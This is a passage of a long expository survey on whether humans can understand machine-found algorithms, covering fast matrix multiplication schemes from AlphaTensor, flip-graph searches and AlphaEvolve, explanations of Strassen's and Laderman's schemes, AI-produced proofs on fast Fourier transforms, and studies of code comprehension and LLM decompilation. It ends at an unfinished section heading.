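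Tables of coefficients would be just as hard to read whichever kind of search had produced them. Quanta Magazine's *AI Reveals New Possibilities in Matrix Multiplication* attributes the difficulty to AlphaTensor, which searches without human ideas of what a good algorithm looks like and "can't explain its choices". But Kauers and Moosbauer found their scheme with a conventional search that repeatedly modifies an existing scheme, and they also published it without an explanation.

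Other researchers could still use AlphaTensor's results without needing to understand how its schemes worked. Kauers and Moosbauer had not searched for 4 by 4 schemes before, because they believed that no scheme could use fewer than 49 products. Once they knew that 47 was possible, they found their own 47-product scheme in a week of computing, starting from the ordinary 64-product method. They also reduced AlphaTensor's 96-product scheme for 5 by 5 matrices to 95 products within seconds.

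### More than 14,000 ways to use 49 products

AlphaTensor also found a great many new schemes with 49 products for ordinary 4 by 4 matrices. Before that, the only known 49-product schemes came from applying Strassen's 2 by 2 scheme twice. Two schemes are equivalent if they differ only superficially, such as in the order of the products or the coordinates used for the matrices. All seven-product schemes for 2 by 2 matrices are equivalent to Strassen's, so an explanation of one covers them all.

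Fawzi and colleagues proved that at least 14,235 of AlphaTensor's schemes are not equivalent to one another or to Strassen's scheme used twice. (DeepMind's *AlphaTensor* (2022), the accompanying code repository, lists 14,236.) They did this by calculating properties that all equivalent schemes share. For one property, they wrote the coefficients of each product as three 4 by 4 matrices and counted the independent rows in each. Strassen's scheme used twice has one product in which all three matrices have four independent rows, 12 in which they have two, and 36 in which they have one. AlphaTensor's schemes had 38 different patterns, 37 of them new. A finer test based on the same principle separated most of the rest.

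These calculations prove that two schemes are different without anyone having to understand either of them. They are of little help in working out how many ideas the collection contains, since one idea might account for thousands of schemes. The same question came up with the 5,602 shortest programs for sorting three numbers, but in that case a known explanation probably covered many of them.

The new schemes seem harder to read than Strassen's scheme used twice, which has 432 nonzero coefficients. They have between 455 and 636, so even the sparsest has more terms to follow. Also, only about 0.2% of them have a symmetry in which the three tables can trade places without changing the scheme. In a scheme with this symmetry, most products come in groups of three, and a reader who understands one product in a group also understands the other two.

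### Extra additions that run faster

The number of multiplications doesn't determine how fast a scheme runs. In one experiment, Fawzi and colleagues added measured running time to AlphaTensor's reward. They divided 8,192 × 8,192 matrices into 16 blocks each and searched for the fastest way to combine the blocks on a particular processor. On an Nvidia V100 graphics processor, the best scheme ran 8.5% faster than standard multiplication, while Strassen's scheme applied twice ran 4.3% faster. On Google's second-generation AI chip, the figures were 10.3% and 6.6%.

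These schemes use as many multiplications as applying Strassen's scheme twice, and more additions. They are faster because the compiler, XLA, can merge several of their operations into one. The speedup also depended on the hardware, and fell to 2.8% and 4.4% when the researchers ran each scheme on the other processor.

Even measuring the benefit was difficult. Repeated measurements of a single scheme's advantage over Strassen's ranged from 4% to 11.6%, mainly because the graphics processor kept changing its clock speed. The researchers got steadier results by timing the two schemes one right after the other.

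As with AlphaDev's programs tuned for speed, a reader can't tell from the scheme alone why it has the extra steps. A compiler update could remove the advantage even if the scheme's coefficients stayed the same.

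## How mathematicians explained fast arithmetic algorithms

Strassen's scheme, much like AlphaTensor's 47 products, first appeared as a list of formulas without an explanation. Grochow and Moore (2017) recount in *Designing Strassen's Algorithm* that Strassen had been working through the possibilities to prove that seven products could not be enough. In his 1969 paper, he remarks that "one easily sees" that the formulas are correct. Grochow and Moore agree that the formulas are easy to check, but complain that checking them gives no sense of why such a scheme exists.

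Mathematicians spent almost 50 years looking for the reason. Grochow and Moore cite eight attempts from 1971 to 2016, and find that each relies on a special-purpose construction or on calculations that reveal little. Another attempt, from 1988, uses symmetry but depends on what they call a "seemingly magical property" of one multiplication table. In *On symmetries of the Strassen algorithm* (2014), Burichenko found 36 transformations that rearrange the seven products without changing the scheme, and took this as indirect evidence that the best scheme for 3 by 3 matrices would also be highly symmetric.

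### Seven products from a triangle

Grochow and Moore's own explanation starts with three arrows from the center of an equilateral triangle to its corners: (1, 0), (−1/2, √3/2) and (−1/2, −√3/2). The arrows add up to zero. They are also evenly spaced, so projecting any vector onto each arrow and adding the projections gives 3/2 times the original vector.

For a matrix A and two arrows u and v, let A[u, v] be the dot product of u with Av. This is a weighted sum of A's entries, with weights fixed by u and v. For the first two arrows, it is −a1/2 + (√3/2)a2. Because the arrows are evenly spread, summing A[u, v] × B[v, w] over the three choices of v gives 3/2 times (AB)[u, w].

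Multiplying matrices this way takes 27 products, one for each choice of u, v and w, which is far worse than the usual eight. The trick is to subtract something from each factor so that most of the 27 vanish:

AB = (a1 + a4)(b1 + b4) I + 8/27 × the sum of (A[u, v] − A[u, u]) (B[v, w] − B[v, v]) M[u, w]

Here I is the identity matrix, and M[u, w] is a fixed matrix that distributes the product among the outputs. Each of its entries is a coordinate of u − w times a coordinate of w. The first bracket is zero if u = v, the second is zero if v = w, and M is zero if u = w. This leaves six terms, one for each ordering of the three different arrows. With the product at the front, there are seven products in total.

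Expanding the three differences into eight groups of terms shows that the formula is correct. In six groups, one of the arrows appears only once, so adding over its three choices gives zero. Of the other two groups, one gives AB and the other gives −(a1 + a4)(b1 + b4) I, which the product at the front cancels. For instance, if A and B are the identity matrix, the front product contributes 4I and the other six contribute −3I, which leaves I.

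The front product is also the first product in Strassen's scheme. The other six look different, but a change of coordinates turns any seven-product scheme for 2 by 2 matrices into Strassen's, including this one.

The explanation lets a reader predict what happens when someone alters the scheme. The four corners of a square also add up to zero and point evenly in all directions, so they work too, but there are 24 ways to pick three different corners in order, so the scheme takes 25 products. For 3 by 3 matrices, the natural choice is the four corners of a tetrahedron. In general, n by n matrices need n + 1 arrows and n³ − n + 1 products, which gives 25 products for 3 by 3 and 61 for 4 by 4, only slightly fewer than the 27 and 64 of the ordinary method. Grochow and Moore note that no other set of arrows with these properties does better.

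The explanation also covers fewer number systems than the scheme does. It divides by 2 and 3 and uses √3, whereas Strassen's formulas contain only 0, 1 and −1 and work in any arithmetic. Division by 2 is impossible modulo 2, for example, which is the arithmetic of AlphaTensor's 47-product scheme. Grochow and Moore left open whether an equally clear proof exists for every number system. Their short proof simplifies one section of a longer paper, Grochow and Moore (2016), *Matrix multiplication algorithms from group orbits*, in which they found symmetric schemes by hand for matrices up to 5 by 5.

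### Laderman's scheme in four overlapping pieces

In 1976 Laderman published a scheme that multiplies 3 by 3 matrices with 23 products. Some of its factors are sums of seven entries, and nothing in the formulas suggests where these sums came from. Sedoglavic (2017) builds Laderman's scheme from 2 by 2 schemes in *Laderman matrix multiplication algorithm can be constructed using Strassen algorithm*.

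The ordinary method uses 27 products of the form aij × bjk, where i, j and k can each be 1, 2 or 3. Eight of them have no index equal to 1. These eight amount to a 2 by 2 multiplication, so a variant of Strassen's scheme can do their work with seven products. Sedoglavic makes three more copies of this seven-product scheme by exchanging 1 and 2 in two of the three positions i, j and k. The four copies have 28 products, which reduce to 23 as follows:

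- All four copies contain a33 × b33. The scheme needs it only once, which leaves 25 products.
- Twelve of the others form six pairs that can merge. In one pair, both products multiply a23 by a sum of entries from b and add the result to c23. A single product can multiply a23 by both sums together. Merging all six pairs leaves 19 products.
- The copies miss four of the 27 ordinary products, such as a11 × b11. Adding these gives 23.

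The copies also include some ordinary products too often, six of them twice and a33 × b33 four times. Fixing this only changes coefficients, so it takes no further multiplications. For example, 2 × b33 in the merged product for a23 becomes b33.

Sedoglavic identifies the result as Laderman's scheme because the coefficient matrices of its products have the same pattern of ranks. That isn't quite a proof, since many of AlphaTensor's 4 by 4 schemes share a rank pattern without being equivalent. Sedoglavic also started from Laderman's scheme, which can be cut down to a 2 by 2 scheme in 27 ways by removing rows and columns. Exactly four of these leave a seven-product scheme, as expected from the construction.

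Laderman's scheme was easier to explain than the 41 years between it and this account suggest. Sedoglavic acknowledges that Ondrej Sýkora published very similar results in 1977, only a year after Laderman. But Sedoglavic used computer algebra software to find the connection, through calculations that would be "tedious or impossible by hand". The finished explanation is much easier to follow than it was to find. It covers only Laderman's scheme, and Sedoglavic doesn't study the 23-product schemes that aren't equivalent to it.

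### Flips

For many machine-found schemes, the closest thing to a derivation is the path a search took to reach them. *Flip Graphs for Matrix Multiplication* describes Kauers and Moosbauer's search, which beat AlphaTensor's record for 5 by 5 matrices within days. The search moves at random through a "flip graph", in which each point is a correct scheme and a link joins two schemes if a small transformation turns one into the other. It could improve AlphaTensor's result so quickly because that result was also a point in the graph, where the search could start.

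A flip applies to two products that share a factor. Suppose a × b goes to output c, and a × b′ goes to output c′. The flip replaces a × b with a × (b + b′), which still goes to c. This adds an extra a × b′ to c, so the scheme now subtracts a × b′ from c as well as adding it to c′, and the outputs stay the same. Flips don't reduce the number of products, but they sometimes produce two products that can merge, like the pairs in Laderman's scheme.

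Chen and Kauers (2025), in *Flip Graphs for Polynomial Multiplication*, use flips to derive Karatsuba's algorithm, a classic shortcut for multiplying long numbers. In the simplest case, one number has the digits a1 and a0, and the other has b1 and b0. The outputs c2, c1 and c0 count the hundreds, tens and units. Two flips and a merge are enough:

| Step | First product | Second product | Third product | Fourth product |
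|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary method | a0 × b0 → c0 | a0 × b1 → c1 | a1 × b0 → c1 | a1 × b1 → c2 |
| Flip the products with a0 | a0 × b0 → c0 − c1 | a0 × (b0 + b1) → c1 | a1 × b0 → c1 | a1 × b1 → c2 |
| Flip the products with a1 | a0 × b0 → c0 − c1 | a0 × (b0 + b1) → c1 | a1 × (b0 + b1) → c1 | a1 × b1 → c2 − c1 |
| Merge the middle two | a0 × b0 → c0 − c1 | (a0 + a1) × (b0 + b1) → c1 | – | a1 × b1 → c2 − c1 |

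The entry "c0 − c1" means the scheme adds the product to c0 and subtracts it from c1. For 23 × 47, the three products are 3 × 7 = 21, 5 × 11 = 55 and 2 × 4 = 8. The number of tens is 55 − 21 − 8 = 26, so the answer is 800 + 260 + 21 = 1,081.

This path works as an explanation because each flip has a purpose. The two middle products go to the same output, and the flips also give them the same factor, so they can merge. Someone who understands this can apply it to blocks of digits or look for the same opportunity in another problem.

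The steps of a long random walk have no such purposes. Kauers and Moosbauer's program chose its flips at random on the way to its 47-product scheme. A record of the walk would prove the final scheme correct, but multiplying out the brackets proves that with much less work. The existence of a path also can't explain why a good scheme needs so few products. According to *GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over F₂* (2026), every scheme can be reached from every other if merges can also run backwards, so there is a path to every bad scheme too.

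Later researchers changed the graph. One group set another record for 5 by 5 matrices by adding moves that temporarily make a scheme longer. Moosbauer and Poole searched only symmetric schemes, which excludes many schemes but makes the search much smaller. In 2025 they found schemes with 93 products for 5 by 5 matrices and 153 for 6 by 6. Kauers and Wood (2025), in *Exploring the Meta Flip Graph for Matrix Multiplication*, linked the graphs for different matrix sizes, so a search can extend a scheme to a larger size or cut it down to a smaller one.

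Some of these changes may also help readers. Symmetric schemes are easier to read, and Sedoglavic found Strassen's scheme inside Laderman's by cutting Laderman's down to a smaller size.

### Forty-eight products for 4 by 4 matrices

AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which language models repeatedly rewrite a program, and the system keeps the versions that score best. In 2025 it improved a program that searches for matrix multiplication schemes. The improved program found a way to multiply 4 by 4 complex matrices with 48 products, one fewer than Strassen's scheme uses when applied twice. People designed neither the new scheme nor the improvements to the program that found it, and even a complete understanding of that program wouldn't explain the scheme.

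People had multiplied 4 by 4 matrices with 48 products before, but only by using a fact about ordinary numbers. Shmuel Winograd's method from 1968 rests on the identity

a1b1 + a2b2 = (a1 + b2)(a2 + b1) − a1a2 − b1b2.

The product a1a2 uses only entries from one row of the first matrix, so all four outputs in that row can share it. Likewise, the outputs in a column can share b1b2. Each of the 16 outputs needs two mixed products, the rows need eight products in total, and the columns need another eight, for a total of 48. Later work on such methods, including Andreas Rosowski's fast commutative algorithms of 2019, reduced the total to 46.

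Winograd's one-line explanation also shows the method's limit. Expanding the brackets gives b2a2 where the answer needs a2b2. These are equal for numbers but usually not for matrices, so the method fails on the blocks of a larger matrix. AlphaEvolve's scheme, like Strassen's, works on blocks. Applied recursively, it multiplies n by n matrices in time proportional to about n^2.79, compared with n^2.81 for Strassen's. *Exploring Commutative Matrix Multiplication Schemes via Flip Graphs* (2025) applies flips to schemes like Winograd's.

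AlphaEvolve's scheme contained imaginary numbers. In *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) removed them with a change of coordinates. The new formulas are long. One of the 48 products multiplies a sum of all 16 entries of the first matrix, with various signs, by a sum of four entries of the second. When Strassen's scheme is applied twice, no factor contains more than four entries.

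Some of this complexity is superficial. The sum of 16 entries adds the first two rows of the matrix and subtracts the other two, which leaves a single row of four numbers. It then adds the last three of these and subtracts the first. In coordinates chosen to suit this product, the sum would be a single entry, although the same change might make other products longer. A reader who counts terms could therefore overestimate how complicated the scheme is.

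Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic made the scheme more useful without knowing why 48 products are enough. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) also improves the scheme, giving a version that suffers less from rounding errors. Both papers take 48 as given, whereas a derivation like Sedoglavic's for Laderman's scheme would have to obtain it by counting.

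### Fast multiplication with a proof attached

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers by an unreleased model. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists two on fast arithmetic. One gives an algorithm for multiplying n-digit integers and the other for computing the Fourier transform of n numbers, both in fewer than n log n steps. Each algorithm comes with an argument for every step, so readers don't have to guess the idea from a table of coefficients.

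Fast integer multiplication already relied on the Fourier transform. *What AI math is like* (Vitalik Buterin, 2026) demonstrates the classic method on 1234 × 5678. The method treats each number's digits as a list, transforms both lists, multiplies matching entries and transforms the result back. This gives 5, 16, 34, 60, 61, 52 and 32, the column totals of ordinary long multiplication, and carrying turns them into 7,006,652. The calculation is done modulo 337, which is large enough because no column total can exceed 4 × 9 × 9 = 324.

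The new multiplication algorithm builds on one that David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven published in 2021, so Harvey was one of the few people who had the background to understand it. Harvey (2026) reports in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* that he tried to read the main paper and soon gave up. He then asked Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's language model, to explain it. He didn't follow its explanations at first either, but he kept asking questions until parts of the argument became clear. After two weeks of very hard work, he understood only a small fraction of the paper. By 20 October he considered the result plausible.

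Most experts had believed that n log n was the best possible running time. In Harvey's account, the time is instead proportional to n times a power of log n, with an exponent that starts with 54 nines after the decimal point. Harvey still calls the improvement enormous. For large enough n, it exceeds all the improvements that he and others had made since 1971.

Harvey wonders whether the writing is at fault, because Fable seemed to take in the whole paper within minutes and could answer detailed questions about it. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for much of her career, had similar trouble with a paper on it from the same release. In messages that her husband printed in Aaronson (2026), *The Mathocalypse*, she calls the paper impossible to read without AI help. She asked a model what one component was supposed to do, and it answered by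 combining claims from all over the paper.

### The square root of the logarithm

A stronger result soon replaced the Fourier result of October. The Walsh-Hadamard transform, a close relative of the Fourier transform that uses only additions and subtractions, shows how the algorithms work. For the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4, the first round replaces each neighboring pair with its sum and difference, which gives 3, −1, 7 and −1. The second round does the same for the first and third numbers and for the second and fourth, which gives 10, −2, −4 and 0. For N numbers, each round takes N operations and there are log₂ N rounds, so the whole calculation takes N log₂ N operations. The rounds follow the same pattern, so a reader who understands one can understand the algorithm even for a million numbers. The fast Fourier transform of 1965 has the same layout.

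OpenAI's first paper lowered the exponent of the logarithm from 1 to slightly less than 1, and other people then lowered it further. *A Numerical Refinement of an Exact Discrete Fourier Transform Bound* (2026), written with the help of OpenAI's Codex, cites several contributions to a public code repository, numbered as high as 4,707. On 24 November OpenAI proved that the right exponent is 1/2. The transform takes about N times the square root of log N operations, and no method built from weighted sums of two values at a time can do substantially better.

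Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, summarizes the 41-page argument in a few paragraphs. The faster method starts from the Walsh-Hadamard transform, written as a product of operators that can act in any order. It processes many inputs at once and suitably shifts their signs. A polynomial then predicts the result at almost every position, and its degree grows only as the square root of the number of operators. The method separately repairs the few exceptions, whose positions are known in advance. If there is one operator for each round of the ordinary algorithm, the degree grows as the square root of log N, which presumably explains the new figure.

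The proof that no circuit does better uses a measure that combines a matrix's rank with its number of nonzero entries. If a circuit for the Fourier transform were too small, the transform's matrix could be written as the sum of a low-rank matrix and a matrix with few nonzero entries. The proof uses the measure to show that this is impossible.

This summary gives the main ideas but not enough detail to write the program. Most of the remaining pages deal with evaluating the polynomial efficiently and extending the method to other transforms.

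Checking the proof took much less effort. A blogger called Ikesan rebuilt the Lean version on an Apple computer in about four hours. The computer accepted all three theorems and rejected a version Ikesan had deliberately altered to claim an exponent of 1/3. A person only has to read the short theorem statements, much as a superoptimizer's user has to trust the target and the equivalence check but doesn't have to read the code. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, accepts such proofs as correct by default and adds that "it might take us years to *understand* the solutions".

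Programmers have no urgent reason to try implementing the algorithm. For a million numbers, log N is about 20 and the square root of log N is about 4.5, so Maier estimates that even a perfect implementation would be at most four or five times as fast. That estimate leaves out the constant factors that the theory ignores. Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*, had already described the October algorithm as faster only in a very theoretical sense.

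### Rewriting the arguments

The fairer comparison is with human proofs, which are often hard to read too. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow recalls spending many hours in 1985 on a handwritten proof by Johan Håstad, until he felt he had checked every step. When his advisor asked for the intuition behind it, Fortnow "had nothing". He only really understood the result years later, when he and Sophie Laplante wrote a different proof. He also says he never fully understood several famous theorems and had to trust the authors and other readers.

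In *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, Pass (2026) rewrote one of OpenAI's results in this way. The October release included a proof that n by n matrices can be multiplied in time close to n^2.25, compared with n^2.79 for AlphaEvolve's scheme. The proof showed that suitable schemes exist but did not construct them. Twenty-four days after the release, Pass gave a construction that produces an explicit identity like Strassen's and applies it to blocks in the usual way.

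Pass isolated one step of OpenAI's argument and turned it into a general tool, which he calls a packing. A packing replaces many polynomial multiplications with fewer multiplications and some extra additions. Unlike Karatsuba's method, which saves work within a single multiplication, a packing saves work across a batch. Combining packings increases the saving, and combining enough of them gives the required identity. Judged by the ability to predict and extend, this is a much deeper understanding than any published of the 47-product scheme, even though the result it explains is far more advanced.

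The speed of this work doesn't mean that n^(9/4) was easier to explain than Strassen's seven products. Pass started from a written proof that named its ideas, while people trying to explain Strassen's scheme had only the formulas. OpenAI's result also attracted far more interest. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes the result's even longer successor, a 111-page paper from November in which OpenAI proved that no method can achieve an exponent below 9/4.

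In other cases, people who got an algorithm from an AI explained it before publishing it. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Khanna, Putterman and Song, 2026) gives a method for finding one in time proportional to the size of the network. Earlier methods either made random choices or took longer by a factor of at most about four for any network that could exist. Removing that factor had been an open problem for decades, and Moshkovitz had spent about two years on it.

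In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) quotes the three authors on how they divided the work. OpenAI's model 6.2 Astra produced the main ideas, with "minimal human intellectual intervention". The authors carefully verified the argument, then worked "to simplify and clarify the treatment". A proof checker could have verified the argument without this last step.

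## Measurements of how length and optimization affect comprehension

Fortnow recalls checking every step of a proof and still lacking the intuition, but that is one reader's experience. Researchers can give the same code to many readers and count their mistakes. Several experiments have tested obscure or optimized code, but none has measured how well people understand superoptimized programs as the programs get longer.

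### Small patterns that mislead readers

An atom of confusion is a tiny piece of valid code that readers tend to misunderstand, although plainer code would do the same thing. For example, *Fixation-related potentials reveal that confusing program code elicits a late frontal positivity* (2024), a study of readers' brain activity, uses a program with two "if" tests and one "else". The indentation makes it hard to see which test the "else" belongs to. The computer ignores indentation and attaches the "else" to the second test.

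*Understanding misunderstandings in source code* (Gopstein, Iannacone and colleagues, 2017) collected such patterns from C code already known to be confusing. In an experiment with 73 participants, the patterns caused significantly more misunderstandings than the plain versions did. In a second experiment with longer programs, 43 participants made significantly more errors on the obscure versions.

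In *Atoms of Confusion in Java*, Langhout (2021) repeated the first experiment with 132 computer science students. Each student predicted the output of seven short programs and rated how certain they were. Seven of the 14 atoms tested made mistakes between 2.7 and 56 times more likely. The certainty ratings were meant to identify students who were wrong but believed they had understood. Kowalewski made this kind of mistake when praising a program that always returned c.

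Length can't explain these results, because the plain version of an atom is often longer. For example, a = b++ copies b into a and then adds 1 to b. Writing these steps as two statements makes the program longer but harder to misread.

The results apply to only part of what makes superoptimized code hard to understand. *Atoms of Confusion in Java* explains that the definition of an atom excludes code that is difficult because of the calculation itself. Atoms are therefore a good model for the RS/6000's carry flag, which surprised an experienced compiler writer, but a poor one for Warren's division trick. A reader can know what each instruction in Warren's program does and still not see why dividing n by n − 1 helps exchange two bits.

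*Prevalence of Confusing Code in Software Projects* (2018) found that atoms are also common, appearing once every 23 lines on average in 14 popular C and C++ projects. Programmers in those projects tended to put comments next to atoms, but a superoptimizer's output has no comments.

### Machine-made descriptions of instructions

To check assembly code, a solver needs formulas that give each instruction's outputs in terms of its inputs. People usually write these formulas by hand from the processor's manual. In *Stratified Synthesis* (2016), Heule, Schkufza and colleagues generated them with STOKE instead, which allowed a direct comparison with handwritten formulas.

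They started with 51 instructions whose formulas they trusted, plus a few helper operations such as splitting a register in two. For each new instruction, STOKE searched for a program of trusted instructions that gave the same results on a set of tests. That program's formula became a candidate formula for the instruction. STOKE then looked for a second program, and a solver compared the two. If the two programs gave different results on some input, the system ran the instruction on that input to find out which program was wrong. Once an instruction had a formula, later searches could use it as a building block.

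This produced formulas for 1,795 of the 2,918 instruction variants that Heule and colleagues wanted to cover. About 1,432 of these also had a handwritten formula in STOKE. The solver proved 1,378 pairs equivalent, and another four once it was told that the order of a floating-point addition doesn't matter. The remaining 50 pairs differed, and the machine-made formula was right every time. (The abstract in the conference program gives slightly different figures, with 58 errors.)

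The machine-made formulas were similar in size to the handwritten ones, and in all but 11 cases they contained the same number of operations that are hard for a solver, such as multiplications. The programs behind them could be very long. One would have 3,526 instructions if every building block were replaced by its own program. Such a program could still have a manageable description because the system simplified the formulas and considered size when choosing among several.

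This didn't always work. Dasgupta, Park and colleagues (2019), in *A Complete Formal Semantics of x86-64 User-Level Instruction Set Architecture*, used the formulas as the basis for a fuller set. One of the original formulas had 8,971 terms, and they reduced it to seven. The instruction it described only shifts a 32-bit number to the right by an amount held in another register. A solver can confirm that such a long formula and its short replacement are equivalent, but only the short one helps a person understand what the instruction does.

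In the 2018 thesis *Guided randomized search over programs for synthesis and program optimization*, Heule says that the learned formulas contain no errors. A year later, Dasgupta and colleagues ran their own versions on real processors with more than 7,000 test inputs, and found mistakes in the simplification rules that had shortened Heule's formulas. One rule replaced x + 0 with x, which is wrong when x is −0, because −0 + 0 is 0 and floating-point arithmetic treats −0 and 0 as separate values. Another replaced x − x with 0, which is wrong when x is the special value "not a number".

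People had made more mistakes than the machine. Dasgupta and colleagues found errors in STOKE's handwritten formulas for another 42 instruction variants, 12 of which had addition and subtraction swapped. They also found errors in Intel's manual.

Their paper is one of the few to record how long the work took. Describing 3,155 instruction variants took eight person-months, and the lead author already knew the processor well. They had first tried to extend Heule and colleagues' search by adding 58 trusted instructions as building blocks. The extended search produced descriptions of 70 more variants in 20 minutes, then nothing new in two days. They concluded that choosing better building blocks would take about as much insight into an instruction as describing it by hand.

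### Recognizing equivalent programs

Li, Wei and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of language models on superoptimized code in *EquiBench*. They used STOKE to make 400 pairs of x86-64 programs, each 8 to 29 lines long, with an average of 14. The task was to determine whether the two programs in a pair always gave the same output. This was true of half the pairs, so guessing would score 50%. The 17 models averaged 65.8%, and the best, OpenAI's o3-mini, scored 84.5%.

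| Model | Correct on equivalent pairs | Correct on inequivalent pairs |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 69.5% | 99.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.5% | 99.0% |
| o1-mini | 50.0% | 98.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 44.0% | 94.5% |

The high scores in the last column are weak evidence of understanding, because a model could do very well on the inequivalent pairs by answering "no" whenever two programs looked different. The "yes" answers are more informative. O3-mini accepted 139 of the 200 equivalent pairs and only one of the 200 inequivalent ones, so its "yes" answers were nearly always right, but about a quarter of its "no" answers were wrong.

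These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones are much stronger. Li and colleagues asked only for a yes or no, so a correct answer doesn't show that the model could explain the code. They don't break the assembly results down by length. The best score on a set of C programs averaging 541 lines was lower, at 68.8%, but those pairs came from a different kind of change and used a different definition of equivalence.

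### More heavily optimized assembly

Tests of decompilation, which turns machine code back into a higher-level language, often compare optimization levels. In *ATLAS*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used language models to translate assembly into unoptimized code in the LLVM compiler's internal language.

Zhu and colleagues' system, ATLAS, gives a model similar examples, compiles and tests its answer, and returns any errors for up to five rounds of repair. On one benchmark, 94.5% of its translations of x86-64 programs passed all their tests, averaged over four optimization levels. The model could correct its mistakes between attempts, so this figure doesn't measure how well it would read the code unaided. The average also doesn't show whether longer programs were harder.

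In *SoK*, Kohli, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested decompilation systems on 45,000 samples from nine processor architectures and five optimization settings. They found that the systems performed worse on aggressively optimized code, and that removing the names of functions and variables mainly made the output less readable.

Older studies found smaller effects. *CP-BCS* (2023) describes a system that writes one-sentence summaries of machine code, scored by how much their wording overlaps with a human summary. Between light and heavy optimization, its score fell from 29.75 to 26.66 on ARM code but only from 26.57 to 26.38 on 32-bit x86 code. In *Augmenting Decompiler Output with Learned Variable Names and Types* (2021), optimization made little difference to how well a system guessed variable types. The system's input was the output of a conventional decompiler, which had probably already undone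 some of the compiler's changes.

### Fluent explanations and correct ones

A score for wording is a poor measure of whether a description is true. "Returns the larger of two numbers" and "returns the smaller of two numbers" differ by only one word. Running the translated code is a better test, but it covers only the inputs tried. Kohli and colleagues warn that language models can write flawless-looking code that behaves slightly differently from the original. *CODEFUSE-DEBENCH* (2026) therefore scores readability separately from whether the code compiles and whether it works.

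Human ratings have the same weakness as scores for wording. *ALT4Decompile* (2025) had 12 participants with varying experience each compare four decompiled versions of ten functions and vote on which helped them most. The participants could see the original source code, and nobody tested what they understood. *FidelityGPT* (2025) reports a similar study in which 15 people judged code before and after a model repaired it.

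An explanation of assembly can also rely on the original source without saying so. *C-ing Clearly* (2025) describes a method in which a model explains assembly while also seeing the C program, which it must not mention. The explanation may be good, but it isn't evidence that anyone could have worked it out from the assembly alone.

A translation can also be correct without explaining the code. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, the compiler turned an if-else choice into branchless code. ChatGPT-4o's translation passed the tests but was still branchless. The model evidently followed the compiled instructions, but nothing in its translation showed that it had recognized the original if-else choice.

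### Why compiler-optimized code is different

Results on compiler-optimized code apply best to superoptimized code where the difficulty comes from assembly itself. Both lack variable names, reuse registers and contain unfamiliar instructions, and both may replace jumps with conditional moves.

But compilers often make code faster by making it longer. In an example from *SLaDe* (2023), gcc's highest optimization setting turned a small loop into 55 lines of assembly. The compiler wrote out several passes of the loop in a row and added vector instructions to process several numbers at once. Most of those lines repeat one idea, so a reader who recognizes the technique can skip many of them. A superoptimizer that minimizes length would remove as much of this repetition as it could.

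Compiler-optimized code also still partly resembles its source program. *CcNav* (2020) found that analysts reading such code spend much of their effort matching lines of assembly to lines of source. They could match gcc's four partial products in Montgomery multiplication to the source this way, but STOKE's version uses one wide multiplication instead, so most of the source lines have no counterpart in it.

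The two differences have opposite effects. Length probably matters less in compiler output because much of that output is repetitive, while superoptimized code is harder to read at any length because it has no matching source. The decompilation results therefore can't show how quickly superoptimized code becomes harder to read as it gets longer.

### An experiment nobody seems to have run

No published controlled study appears to have asked people to read superoptimizer output of increasing length. The nearest large set of human data comes from 48 people who reverse engineered software, some with help from language models. *Humans vs. Machines* (2026) uses their records as a standard for judging AI agents, but the programs didn't come from a superoptimizer.

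A direct experiment could use superoptimized programs of 4, 8, 16 and 32 instructions, with several different functions at each length. Readers would need to know assembly, and a short lesson on carries and masks would keep unfamiliar instructions from dominating the results. Exhaustive search can find guaranteed shortest programs of up to about eight instructions. Most of the longer programs would have to come from random or learned search, so some may contain unnecessary steps. It would also be useful to include several programs for the same function, since Warren's solutions for exchanging two bits differ greatly in difficulty even at the same length.

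The effect of code's length on comprehension is hard to separate from the effect of what it computes, because a function whose shortest program has 32 instructions is usually more complicated than one that needs four. The experiment therefore needs to compare superoptimized code with an ordinary compiler's code for the same function, which will usually be longer, and with plain code of the same length, which will usually do something simpler.

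In a comprehension experiment, the choice of questions matters as much as the choice of programs. *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* (2021) warns that participants may complete a task through shortcuts, without understanding the code. Anyone who knows that Massalin's four-instruction program finds a minimum can give its output for 3 and 10 without reading it. It would be better to ask what the program returns if its "and" is changed to an "or", and for which inputs that result is still the minimum.

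With that change, the program returns X if X is at least as large as Y, and Y − 1 otherwise, so it is still correct only when Y equals X or X + 1. Tracing 3 and 10 gives 9, which is wrong. A few such traces would probably miss the inputs that still give the right answer, but a reader who understands the mask can work them out. To show the highest grade of understanding, participants could write a program for a related function, such as the maximum.

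Each reader should see the programs in a random order, because an idiom learned from one makes the next easier. The study should also set a time limit and include readers who run out of time in the analysis. Leaving them out would make the hardest programs look easier than they are, since the results would cover only the fastest readers.

The main result would be how the gap between superoptimized and plain code changes with length. If superoptimized programs took twice as long to explain as plain ones at both 4 and 32 instructions, they would be harder to read, but length would add no more difficulty than it does for plain code. If the ratio rose from two at 4 instructions to ten at 32, length would be adding more difficulty to superoptimized code than to plain code.

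The same experiment could test written explanations. Some readers would get only the program, and others would also get an explanation from a person or a language model before predicting the effects of changes. A fluent but wrong explanation should lower readers' scores. Language models could answer the questions too, but only about new programs, since they may have seen famous ones in training. An emulator could check predicted outputs by running the altered program, and a solver could check answers about which inputs still work.

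## What happened when machine-found code entered real software

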